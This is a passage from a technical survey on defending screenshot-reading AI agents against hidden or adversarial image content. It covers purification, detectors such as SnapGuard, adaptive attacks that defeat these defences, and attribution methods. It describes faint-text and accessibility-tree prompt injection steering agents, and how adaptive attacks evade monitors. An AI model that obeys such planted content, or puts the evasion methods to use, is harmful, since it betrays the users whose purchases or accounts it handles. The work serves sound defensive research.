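Zhang and colleagues, who measured how well models read faint text, suggest enhancing the contrast of screenshots before the model sees them. They expect this to either make the text visible to people or wash it out, and they describe the protection as partial. Washing the text out protects the agent directly. Making it visible helps only if somebody looks at the enhanced image, because the model could already read the text.

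### Smoothing, compression and noise

Shrinking an image averages out many fine patterns, but the image-scaling attacks described earlier use shrinking to make text appear. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that developers limit the size of the images they accept instead of shrinking them.

Blur, like downscaling, averages neighbouring pixels, but it keeps the image the same size. If a hidden pattern raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8, blur largely cancels it. Blur preserves the shape of a faint letter many pixels wide but softens small print on the page.

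JPEG compression can erase a small change to an image or enlarge it, because it rounds values. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings, and rounds the result. With a step of 16, a strength of 34 becomes 2, which the software later restores as 32. If an attacker raises the strength from 34 to 38, the result is still 2 and the change vanishes. If the attacker raises it to 41, the result is 3, which the software restores as 48, so a change of 7 becomes a change of 16.

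Another method adds random noise to each pixel to disrupt a precise pattern. The noise can also make the model misread the image, so the software runs the model on several noisy copies and takes the most common answer or averages the scores. If the model is right on 70 percent of copies and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five copies is right about 84 percent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on images where the model is usually wrong.

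Diffusion purification adds much more noise, then has a generative model restore the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a well-known version called DiffPure. The first step is

x_t = √α × x + √(1 − α) × n

Here x is the original image, n is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. At a noise level commonly used with DiffPure, α is about 0.94. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 33 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. That is about four times the largest change allowed by a perturbation bound of 8/255.

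The generative model has learned what ordinary images look like, and replaces the noise with plausible detail that may not match the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation and seldom undo it. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier work in *CODEFEND*, point out that a purified image can differ from the clean original even more than the attacked image does.

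### Simple transforms against attacks on agents

Seip and Hein tried simple transforms on altered product pictures that made agents favour a target product over four others. After JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting, agents chose the target 22.6 percent of the time on average, down from 87.2 percent and close to the 20 percent expected by chance. Blur worked nearly as well, but darkening the picture had almost no effect.

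JPEG changed some pixels by up to 101 levels, while the attacker had changed none by more than 8. Photos compressed at this quality usually look normal, which is another reason not to judge a pixel change's visibility by its size.

The same compression did much less in a study by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. Their attack altered one picture on a page by up to 16/255 so that the agent would click on it. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the success rate only from 91.9 to 75.2 percent, and blur lowered it to 82.5 percent. The strongest noise they tried lowered it to 45.7 percent, but also cut the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages from 100 to 58.5 percent. (The starting figure is 100 because they kept only tasks that the agent had completed correctly.)

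### Purifying full-size images

Earlier diffusion purifiers shrank every image to the size their generative model expected, often 256 by 256 pixels. That may be acceptable for a photo of a cat, but it makes the text on a screenshot illegible. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead cut full-size images into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purified each tile and blended the tiles together.

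The researchers tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks. It had to answer questions about photos containing text, from the TextVQA collection, and pick a requested product from five on a mock shop page. They used 250 photos and 200 shop pages to measure how much accuracy the agent loses under each defence when nobody is attacking.

In the photo task, the attacks changed pixels by up to 8/255. The attacker knew the agent's model and task but not the defence. The researchers built several attacks and scored each defence against the most damaging attack for each image. Without a defence, the agent's accuracy on 126 attacked photos was 22.8 percent. Heavy JPEG compression, at quality 20, raised it to 57.1 percent, and a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, shortened to four steps, raised it to 87.6 percent.

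JPEG's score depended on what the attacker had prepared for. It was 66.9 percent until the researchers added one attack designed to withstand heavier compression. They also calculated how many of the attacker's changes rounding should erase, but that number only weakly predicted whether the model would answer correctly (correlations of 0.19 for photos and 0.26 for shop pages).

On the shop pages, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. People can see a change this large, although two annotators could still tell what the products were. The shop results therefore concern pictures that a reviewer might take for poor photos, not strictly hidden content. Three of the eight attacks were designed to survive ordinary web processing. Without a defence, the eight attacks made the agent choose the wrong product on 43 of 60 pages.

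Reducing the colours to 16 levels per channel did not help here, and the agent was correct on 26.7 percent of the attacked pages. Among the simple transforms that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than Divide-and-Conquer did, the best reached 40.0 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for Divide-and-Conquer. The researchers found a similar gap on new pages and with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

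They also ran the attack by Seip and Hein on their own shop pages. JPEG compression and blur kept the agent's accuracy at 95.0 to 96.7 percent against this attack, but at only 28.3 to 31.7 percent against the larger perturbations designed for web processing. A developer who tested only Seip and Hein's attack would have concluded that these defences worked.

A purifier that could locate an attacker's changes to a page could also show a reviewer where they are. Divide-and-Conquer normally applies more noise to areas that draw the model's attention, but removing this feature made no clear difference to the results. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each image needs. A smooth perturbation to a product photo barely changed this estimate, because the software treated the altered photo as ordinary content. Purifying the whole page with one fixed noise level worked better.

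Purifying an image doesn't necessarily remove the perturbation. After Divide-and-Conquer processed the product photo, most of a smooth perturbation remained, even though the agent usually chose correctly.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will meet. An attacker who knows that an agent compresses its screenshots, for example, can look for a change that still works after compression. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it can therefore look much stronger than it is. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2018 and 2020 that exposed this weakness in earlier purifiers.

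Diffusion purifiers have a similar history. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reported 70.64 percent accuracy under adaptive attack on the small photos of CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later tests showed earlier studies had overestimated the purifiers' benefit. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers against a stronger adaptive attack published in 2025, and both fell to 0.0 percent accuracy. A newer purifier, AAOpt, kept 85.4 percent, but a newer attack may lower that figure.

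Seip and Hein made new versions of their product pictures designed to work under JPEG compression. These raised the average success rate under compression from 22.6 to 41.3 percent, and the rate for Qwen3-VL from 21.6 to 53.3 percent.

Lin and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and let the attack adapt to each shop page. The table compares accuracy on the same pages under ordinary and adaptive attacks.

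| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy, ordinary attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
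| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

The simple transforms lost most of their benefit, and the purifiers with the most noise held up best. These figures are upper limits, because a more persistent attacker might reduce accuracy further. When the researchers ran the attack longer on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell by another 15 points. Their main adaptive test also used only the visible perturbations of up to 64/255, so it doesn't directly measure protection against hidden ones.

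DiffCAP looked far more robust in the original paper by Fu and colleagues. It adds noise in small steps until an image encoder's output stops changing much, then restores the image. The researchers tested it with LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, on general questions about photos. With DiffCAP, accuracy was 69.9 percent on unaltered photos and 65.4 to 66.9 percent under adaptive attacks of up to 8/255.

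Several differences could explain the gap. The perturbations on the shop pages were eight times as large, and Lin and colleagues built some of their attacks to survive processing. Their adaptive attack also calculated exactly how the purifier would respond to each change, whereas Fu and colleagues used an approximation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that a common approximation of this kind works well against blur and JPEG but much less well against diffusion purifiers, so a purifier can pass a test that uses it because the attack was weak.

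None of these experiments tested purification against faint text or text hidden in colour. A purifier that achieves high accuracy against pixel perturbations might not erase a planted sentence, since a generative model might restore readable letters along with the rest of the page.

### The cost on screens full of text

A screenshot is harder to clean than a photo because changing a few pixels can change its meaning. If blur or purification turns $11.99 into $17.99, the agent may reject a cable that is within the user's price limit. A purified price might look sharp and still be wrong, because the generative model that purifies the image fills in plausible detail.

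Shrinking the image reduces accuracy the most. When Lin and colleagues ran Divide-and-Conquer on photos resized to 256 by 256 pixels, the agent's accuracy on clean TextVQA images fell by 35.7 points. At full size, it fell by 4.0 points when the agent took the most common answer from 20 purified copies, and by 10.8 points when the researchers averaged the scores of four copies. The loss therefore depends on how the agent combines the copies as well as on the purifier.

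Fu and colleagues also found that the transforms degraded text more than other content. DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 74.5 to 70.3 percent on questions about ordinary photos and from 37.1 to 28.3 percent on questions about text. DiffPure lowered accuracy on the text questions to 20.9 percent.

Mild image processing can also make clicks less accurate. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that find the right place to click on a screen. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy from 84.20 to 79.25 percent, but UGround's only from 88.29 to 87.50 percent. Blur lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy to 80.82 percent and UGround's to 87.66 percent.

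Small losses may add up over a task. Suppose a transform makes an agent fail an extra 3 percent of steps, the failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one extra failure is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

Real agents often notice and correct a mistake, so the loss may be smaller. Lin and colleagues measured only single decisions.

Lin and colleagues found that purifying only the parts of a page that the agent doesn't need to read closely is no better than purifying the whole page, because the attacker and the agent depend on the same parts. An attack confined to the strokes of letters succeeded on 64 percent of 50 photos, while an attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 5 percent of 21. On shop pages, purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying everything.

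Purification also takes time, and Seip and Hein expected the delay to make it impractical for agents. Divide-and-Conquer took about 46 seconds to produce one purified copy of a shop page with its original 200 steps, and about one second with four steps on a powerful graphics processor. The shop test used four copies, which took about four seconds. That is a tolerable wait before a purchase but a long one before every click, and the screen may change in the meantime.

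### Showing the reviewer more

Enhancing a copy for the reviewer avoids most of these drawbacks, because the agent still works from the original screenshot. The enhanced copy can be ugly or garble small print, as long as the reviewer can compare it with a normal view.

The most basic improvement is to show reviewers the image the model receives. Trail of Bits advises developers to always give users this preview, even in command-line tools. Google's Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size image while the model received a smaller one, so even a careful user was inspecting the wrong version. Gemini CLI had no preview.

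If the agent's software sanitizes the screenshot, a reviewer needs both the original and the sanitized version. The model acted on the sanitized image, but the transform may have erased planted text, so a reviewer who sees only that version could miss an attempted attack. If the log stores only the original, the reviewer could blame text that the model never received.

For faint text, the interface could offer a slider that moves the contrast range, along with a view that stretches each small region separately.

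A brightness view won't show the text and icons that Zhang and colleagues hid in colour alone. A reviewer could find them by viewing each colour channel as a separate greyscale image with the contrast stretched. For example, stretching a range of 120–135 to 0–255 turns values of 128 and 129 into 136 and 153. The software should make these views from the exact image the model received, not a compressed copy.

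Reviewers can see text hidden behind a phone's rounded corners by viewing the complete rectangular screenshot, without enhancing it. Zhang and colleagues say that agents can mask the corners before the model reads the image, though they regard this as a workaround.

Another option is a text-recognition overlay, in which a separate program finds text in the screenshot, draws a box around each piece and prints the words beside it in ordinary black type. To save the reviewer from rereading the whole page, it could highlight only text whose contrast falls below a set limit. If a box appears over an apparently blank part of the page with the words "choose the $12.49 cable", the reviewer can read the hidden text without seeing the original letters. The program can miss text that the agent's model can read, so an empty overlay doesn't prove that the page has no hidden content. It also won't find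 icons or pixel perturbations.

These views would give reviewers more to look at, and many already find agents' records too long. A task with 20 screenshots and four extra views of each would have 100 images. Strong contrast stretching would also reveal plenty of harmless detail, such as soft shadows, background gradients and JPEG artifacts around letters. The views are probably more useful for investigating a suspicious step than for routine approval.

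### Why a revealed perturbation looks like noise

Once reviewers can read planted text, they know what the attacker wanted. But a pixel perturbation can influence a model without resembling a word, an object or an instruction.

The weighted sum used earlier to explain these attacks also shows why. Take a tiny image with four pixels and the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. Here are two ways to change each pixel by 8 levels:

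Pattern A: 8 − (−8) + 8 − (−8) = 32

Pattern B: 8 − 8 + (−8) − (−8) = 0

Pattern A changes four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and pattern B changes them by +8, +8, −8 and −8. Both raise two pixels and lower two by the same amount, but only A changes the model's weighted total, because it lines up with the model's weights. In a photo with millions of values, both kinds of pattern could look like grain, and a reviewer can't see from the image how either lines up with the weights.

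Amplifying a hidden pattern doesn't help reviewers. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photos from deepfake software, shows a perturbation at ten times its real strength. According to the paper, standard perturbations are concentrated in fine detail, which helps explain why they look like noise. Software has to subtract the clean photo from the altered one to isolate such a perturbation, and a reviewer checking a shop page seldom has the clean photo.

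Stretching a screenshot's contrast amplifies everything in the picture, including the product's texture, camera noise and compression errors. Suppose the photo of the $12.49 cable then looks grainier than that of the $11.99 one. The seller may have tampered with the photo or may have used a cheap camera. Even if a reviewer knew that someone had added the grain, they couldn't tell by looking at it whether it changed which cable the agent chose.

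## Can a detector flag screens that people and models read differently?

A discrepancy detector raises an alarm when two readings of the same screen or action disagree. Software can run a detector at every step, and the detector can flag a mismatch even if nobody has guessed what might be hidden. The causes it can find depend on which readings it compares.

| Cause of the action | Model's output on two versions of the image | Pixels and page structure | Clicked element and stated reason |
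|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text on a page | Yes, if one version no longer contains the text | Yes, if the text is part of the page structure | Only if the click doesn't fit the reason |
| Text that appears after resizing | Yes, if one version is the full-size screenshot | Only if a program also reads the resized image | Only if the click doesn't fit the reason |
| Small pixel changes in a product photo | Yes, if altering the image disrupts them | No | Only if the click doesn't fit the reason |
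| Grounding error | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the wrong element looks different enough |

### The model's output on two versions of an image

The first detectors of this kind protected image classifiers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes one that runs a classifier on an image and again on a simplified copy with fewer colours or some blur. An ordinary photo should get nearly the same result both times, whereas an attacker's small changes may stop working in the copy. The detector measures the difference as

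score = Σ |p_k − q_k|

where p_k is the probability of label k for the original and q_k is its probability for the copy. If "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. With several simplified copies, the detector uses the highest score.

On ImageNet photos, the best combination raised an alarm when the score exceeded about 1.21. It caught 85.9 percent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 8.3 percent of ordinary photos. It caught every example from some attack methods but only 43.4 percent from one of the earliest, perhaps because that method makes larger changes.

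The attacks in that test didn't take the detector into account. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then designed adaptive attacks that produced the same wrong label with and without squeezing. The two outputs agreed, so the score stayed low and the detector didn't flag the images.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to models that write text. It makes several altered copies of an input and raises an alarm if the model's responses to them differ too much. It correctly classified 82.9 percent of image inputs in the researchers' own tests. But in *WAInjectBench* (2025), a comparison of detectors for attacks against web agents, it caught few malicious images and had the highest false-alarm rate of the image detectors.

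Agents pose a further difficulty because they often have several acceptable choices. Suppose an agent picks each of two equally good cables half the time. If the detector runs the step once on the original page and once on a blurred copy, the choices will differ half the time without any attack. Now suppose faint text makes the agent pick the more expensive cable 95 percent of the time, and blurring removes the text. The chance that the two choices differ is

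0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the same as on the clean page, so a detector that compares single choices can't tell the pages apart. Comparing probabilities works better, scoring the clean page 0 and the attacked one 0.9, but the developer needs either the model's probability for each action or enough repeated runs to estimate it. If the blurred copy still contains legible text, the agent favours the same cable both times with matching probabilities, so this comparison fails too.

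### SnapGuard

SnapGuard, the detector by Du and colleagues, checks a screenshot without running the agent again. It looks for unusually smooth images and for text that suggests someone is trying to direct the agent.

The smoothness check uses the gradient at each pixel, meaning how sharply brightness changes there. It calculates the variance of the gradients' sizes:

φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

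For example, four pixels with gradients of 0, 0, 200 and 200 have a variance of 10,000, while gradients of 90, 110, 90 and 110 have the same average but a variance of only 100. SnapGuard raises an alarm if φ is below 4,450. Two clean images in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672.

Du and colleagues argue that malicious content tends to reduce local variation. A mostly blank page, such as a simple sign-in form, could also score low. Faint text on a busy page would hardly change the score because it adds only weak gradients in a small area.

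To find such text, SnapGuard inverts every pixel with a brightness above 240 and runs text recognition on both the original and the inverted version. The effect on black text depends on its opacity:

| Text on a white page | Original values | After inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% opacity | 250 on 255 | 5 on 0 |
| 5% opacity | 242 on 255 | 13 on 0 |
| 8% opacity | 235 on 255 | 235 on 0 |

At 8 percent, inversion turns the page black but leaves the letters pale, so the text becomes obvious. At 2 and 5 percent, it darkens both the letters and the page without changing the difference between them. A text-recognition program might still read the letters, but inversion doesn't add contrast in the range people are most likely to miss.

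SnapGuard then searches the recognised text for prompts to click something or follow a link, requests for passwords, and attempts to override the user's instructions. In one example, a government form looked harmless, but the inverted version revealed instructions for the agent to abandon the user's task. A hidden product recommendation could be harder to catch because it can look like ordinary advertising.

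Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious and 948 clean images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.75. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.71 when simply asked to look for attacks. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, almost all of it spent on text recognition, while GPT-4o took 14.50 seconds.

The results vary greatly by attack:

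| Images tested | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups with instructions | 70% | 84% | 5% |
| Instructions in ordinary-looking posts | 71% | 92% | 0% |
| Instructions in messages, emails and pop-ups | 81–82% | 89–93% | 2% |
| Commands in added page elements | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Small pixel changes across a web page | 53% | 0% | 2% |
| Altered product pictures, as separate images | 75% | 4% | 45% |
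| Altered product pictures, within screenshots | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| Clean separate images (false alarms) | 4% | 0% | 54% |
| Clean screenshots (false alarms) | 14% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4o did better than SnapGuard on most attacks with written instructions but missed nearly all the pixel changes. SnapGuard caught 53 percent of the page-wide changes, which came from the WebInject attack described earlier. It flagged only 14 percent of clean screenshots, so it does detect something about the altered pages.

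Altered product pictures are closer to the cable example. SnapGuard flagged 75 percent of them when it checked them as separate images. Within screenshots, it flagged 13 percent of the attacked pages and 14 percent of the clean ones, so its alarms did not distinguish the two. One likely reason is that the rest of the page has enough sharp edges to raise φ above the threshold. Checking each picture separately might help, but the detector would first have to find and crop them.

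These attackers didn't design their images to evade SnapGuard. Du and colleagues leave stronger protection against adaptive attacks to future work.

### Pixels and page structure

Software can flag text that is in the DOM or accessibility tree but that a person can't see in the screenshot. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser tool that does this by looking up how the browser displays each piece of text. The prototype mainly checks for low opacity and very small type. It doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it could miss pale grey letters at full opacity.

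This comparison can't find small changes to a product photo because they leave the page structure unchanged, and it has trouble with faint words inside a photo for the same reason. A text-recognition program might find words that aren't in the page structure, but ordinary product photos also contain such words, in logos and labels.

Comparing pixels can also miss changes in structure. Xu built a check that takes a fresh screenshot just before the agent clicks and compares the area around the click target with the same area in the earlier screenshot. The pixel comparison missed an attack that placed a transparent layer over a button, because the button looked the same in both screenshots. In a different attack, the pixel comparison was the only part of Xu's check that caught the change, which it did in all 45 trials.

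A useful detector must also avoid flagging ordinary screens. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, measured how well structure matched pixels in simulated Chinese phone apps. Their software listed the visible elements on each page, hid them one at a time and checked whether the screenshot changed. They tested 10,571 elements on 240 screens.

Hiding 10 of the elements (0.095 percent) didn't change the screenshot. Hiding another 79 (0.75 percent), all low-contrast text, changed it only faintly. A detector that flagged all of these would raise 89 alarms on 240 harmless screens. After the researchers fixed an unrelated problem with icon names, another check of 240 screens found 3 elements that made no difference when hidden and 200 that made only a faint difference.

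These rates understate how often a raw page structure differs from the screen, because the software had already removed elements it classified as invisible. It dropped text with less than 5 percent opacity or a contrast ratio below 1.08. Either rule would remove the black text at 2 percent opacity, which has a contrast ratio of about 1.04. A developer who reused this software in a detector would need to inspect the discarded elements as well as the final list.

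In real apps and websites, the data a detector would compare with the screen can be missing, wrong or out of date. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that in a recent collection of app screens, about 43 percent of the elements that need a description have none, rising to 73 percent for input controls. A detector has nothing to compare with the appearance of those elements. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) collected natural mismatches from 38 live websites, including labels that differed from the visible text and clocks that changed between the capture of the DOM and the screenshot. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent that relies on accessibility data, lists missing, incorrect and outdated entries among its limitations and calls for stronger checks between those entries, recognised text and the visible screen.

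The structure may also be part of an attack. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that read the accessibility tree, sometimes alongside screenshots. One of its nine attacks put instructions in the tree that never appeared on the screen. Across all nine, one agent completed the planted instructions in 82.2 percent of trials with one model and 54.4 percent with another. A detector that uses a language model to read the tree could encounter the same instructions, so the developer can't trust the structure as a record of what the screen should contain.

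### The clicked element and the agent's reason

An agent may say that it will close an alert and then click a button that resets passwords. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies cases like this, in which an agent authorises an action because it is wrong about what is on the screen. The cause may be a grounding error, a manipulated screenshot or a screen that changed before the click. The title borrows a security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

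The detector runs two checks before each click and can block the click if either finds a problem. One check takes the 100-by-100-pixel area around the target and finds the most similar example in a collection of permitted and restricted buttons. The other compares the agent's stated reason for the click with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.

The researchers tested this on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The best version caught 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks (recall) and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones (specificity), blocking the other 29. The image check alone had the same specificity but a recall of 83.1 percent.

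The image check depends on dangerous buttons looking different from safe ones. The researchers tried 20 cases with identical grey buttons labelled Send, Confirm, Open, Submit or Run, where ten of the clicks had a dangerous purpose. The image check caught none of those ten. The text check caught all ten and allowed all ten safe clicks, but the reasons made the difference obvious, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server" for a dangerous click.

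If hidden text leads the agent to pick the $12.49 cable and the agent gives the braided cord as its reason, both the button and the reason look safe. The detector can catch a mistaken click on a delivery plan if the plan's button looks unlike a normal shopping button or the agent's stated reason sounds suspicious. It doesn't establish that the stated reason is true.

A detector also needs a trustworthy picture of the screen. In one demonstration, a tampered screenshot showed a harmless button where the real screen had one that reset passwords. Liu and colleagues point out that the log of a click on that button looks consistent if it contains only the tampered screenshot. A detector would have to take its own picture directly from the display.

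### Is detection easier than getting the right answer?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if speed doesn't matter, a detector that can reject doubtful images has only a small advantage over an image classifier that must work out what every image shows.

Suppose a detector is reliable against all changes up to the perturbation bound ε. It labels the clean image correctly, and it either labels a changed version correctly or rejects it. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that always gives an answer and is reliable against changes up to ε/2:

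1. Give the image to the detector, and use its label if it accepts the image.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search the other images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search must succeed because the clean image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. The detector is reliable up to ε, so the label is still correct.

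Researchers can judge a claim about a detector by the classifier it implies. A detector that is 90 percent reliable against changes of 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90 percent reliable against changes of 4/255. At the time, the best classifier for the small photos in CIFAR-10 reached about 79 percent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

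The proof doesn't rule out a practical detector, because the search could take far too long to run. Tramèr responds that too little training data, rather than too little computing power, seems to limit classifiers, and that the construction needs no more data than the detector.

The proof also assumes that the detector receives only the image and that each image has one correct label. It therefore doesn't cover a detector that reads the page structure or takes its own screenshot. That is a reason to look for evidence outside the agent's image, although an attacker may be able to alter that evidence too. The assumption of one correct label fails when, for example, a page offers two equally suitable cables.

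### How many alarms would be false?

A specificity of 88.8 percent may sound high, but agents take many steps. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean trajectory of 30 steps is

1 − 0.888³⁰ ≈ 0.97

If a detector with 88.8 percent specificity checked each step of a 30-step task and its errors were independent, about 97 percent of harmless tasks would trigger at least one alarm. With SnapGuard's false-alarm rate of 14 percent on clean screenshots, the figure would be about 99 percent. Errors may not be independent, since a page that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another. If the 30 steps covered only five distinct screens and the detector always gave the same result on each, the figure for 88.8 percent specificity would be about 45 percent.

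As with DeAction, most alarms would also be false if bad steps were rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is bad and the detector catches 87.4 percent of these. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.874) / (0.001 × 0.874 + 0.999 × 0.112) ≈ 0.008

If 100 of 100,000 steps were bad, the detector would catch about 87 of them and raise about 11,200 false alarms, so under 1 percent of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who investigated every alarm would spend almost all their time on harmless steps and might start dismissing alarms without checking them.

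For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one clean step in 1,140. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but a detector with a true rate of nearly 10 percent per trial would produce that result about one time in 20. To be similarly confident that the rate is as low as one in 1,140, a developer would need to see about 3,400 independent clean steps without a false alarm.

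These calculations probably overstate how well the detector would work, because the 87.4 percent comes from simulated misplaced clicks. A hidden cause that leads to a plausible choice would probably be harder to catch.

### Combining detectors

Text and image detectors can each catch attacks that the other misses. *WAInjectBench* found that text detectors missed nearly all the pop-ups in one attack, while GPT-4o caught 75 percent of them from screenshots. The best text detectors did better than the image detectors on another attack, which blended written instructions into the page.

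Raising an alarm whenever either of two detectors flags a step increases false alarms. If the detectors are independent and each flags 5 percent of clean steps, together they would flag 9.75 percent. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 0.25 percent, but a bad step would then escape if either detector missed it.

Combining detectors that examine the same pixels may add little protection against an attacker who knows how they work. Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors from separate research groups and found that an adaptive attack could evade all three with only slightly more distortion than it needed to evade the strongest one alone. Attacks designed for one detector also often evaded others.

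A developer could instead run a second, slower check only when the first raises an alarm. Suppose the second check confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and clears 90 percent of the false ones. Of the 100,000 steps in the earlier calculation, about 79 real and 1,120 false alarms would remain, so about one alarm in 15 would be real. This is a large improvement, but reviewers would still see mostly false alarms.

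Running the detector on fewer steps also reduces false alarms. If it checked only the step that places an order, it would raise a false alarm in about 11 percent of clean trajectories. In the cable example, though, the hidden text is on the results page. The detector would need to check that page too, which would raise the rate to about 21 percent.

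## Can attribution find the part of the image that caused an action?

A detector can flag a step as possibly wrong, but it often can't identify which part of the screenshot was responsible. Attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Investigators can choose from four kinds of attribution method, which need different access to the model.

| Method | What the investigator does | Access needed | Works on a closed model? |
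|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual replay | Runs the step again with part of the screenshot altered | The ability to run the model | Yes |
| Gradients | Calculates how sensitive the action's score is to each pixel | The weights | No |
| Attention maps | Plots how much weight the model gives each image token | Attention values from inside the model | No |
| Internal methods | Reads or changes other numbers inside the model as it runs | The weights and all internal values | No |

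A company such as OpenAI can use all four on its own models, but outsiders usually can't. Many of the best multimodal models only let users submit an input and receive an output, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out, so replay is a more realistic option for outsiders than gradients.

### Replaying a step

In counterfactual replay, the investigator keeps the instructions and history the same, replaces one region R of the screenshot and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

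Δ(R) = log π(a | x) − log π(a | x without R)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model takes action a given screenshot x. Suppose an agent clicks on the $12.49 cable with probability 0.90, and covering an apparently blank strip of the page lowers this to 0.30. The score is log 0.90 − log 0.30, or about 1.10. A score of zero means the region made no difference, and a negative score means the region made the action less likely.

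The replay has to start before the agent writes its reasoning for that step. If the reasoning already says the agent will open the $12.49 cable, the agent may click it even after the investigator has removed the cause. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a defence that removes planted instructions from text and reruns the step. Attacks succeeded 0.29 percent of the time when the defence also deleted the reasoning that followed the instructions, and 1.75 percent when it left the reasoning in place.

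The investigator is looking for a region that affects the agent's choice even though nothing visible in it explains why. A high score alone isn't evidence of tampering, because covering the cable's price or name would also change the choice, as it should.

### When each region looks harmless

Now suppose that the same faint recommendation appears in two regions, A and B, and either copy is enough to sway the agent.

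| Screenshot | Probability of the click | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | |
| A replaced | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B replaced | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| A and B replaced | 0.10 | 2.20 |

If either of two regions is enough to cause an action, an investigator who tests one region at a time would wrongly rule out both. This can happen without an attacker planning it. If the agent scrolls a little, the same text may be in both the current and previous screenshots, and covering it in the current one leaves the other copy in the history.

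*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar redundancy in a text-based agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent chose its actions from a written list of those available on each live web page. Adding noise to the model's internal representation of that list changed the agent's choice only when the list was its sole source for the page element. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover it from its record of past actions.

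Kim and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit redundancy by spreading an instruction's influence over several pieces of text to lower the score of each.

An investigator can instead cover the regions first, then restore them one at a time. In the example, restoring A to a page that lacks both copies raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.87, which reveals A's effect. But the investigator has to know what to cover. If the whole page starts out blurred, the agent can't read the product names, so restoring the faint text alone may do nothing.

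### How many runs does it take?

*Less is More* (2025) reports an average of 56 elements per screenshot in one collection of phone screens and 180 in another. Most of these elements have little to do with any one action, and in one example, covering the bottom of the screen didn't change the agent's decision. Faint text in an empty area may not be on any list of elements, so an investigator looking for hidden content would do better to divide the whole screenshot into a grid, such as 10 by 10.

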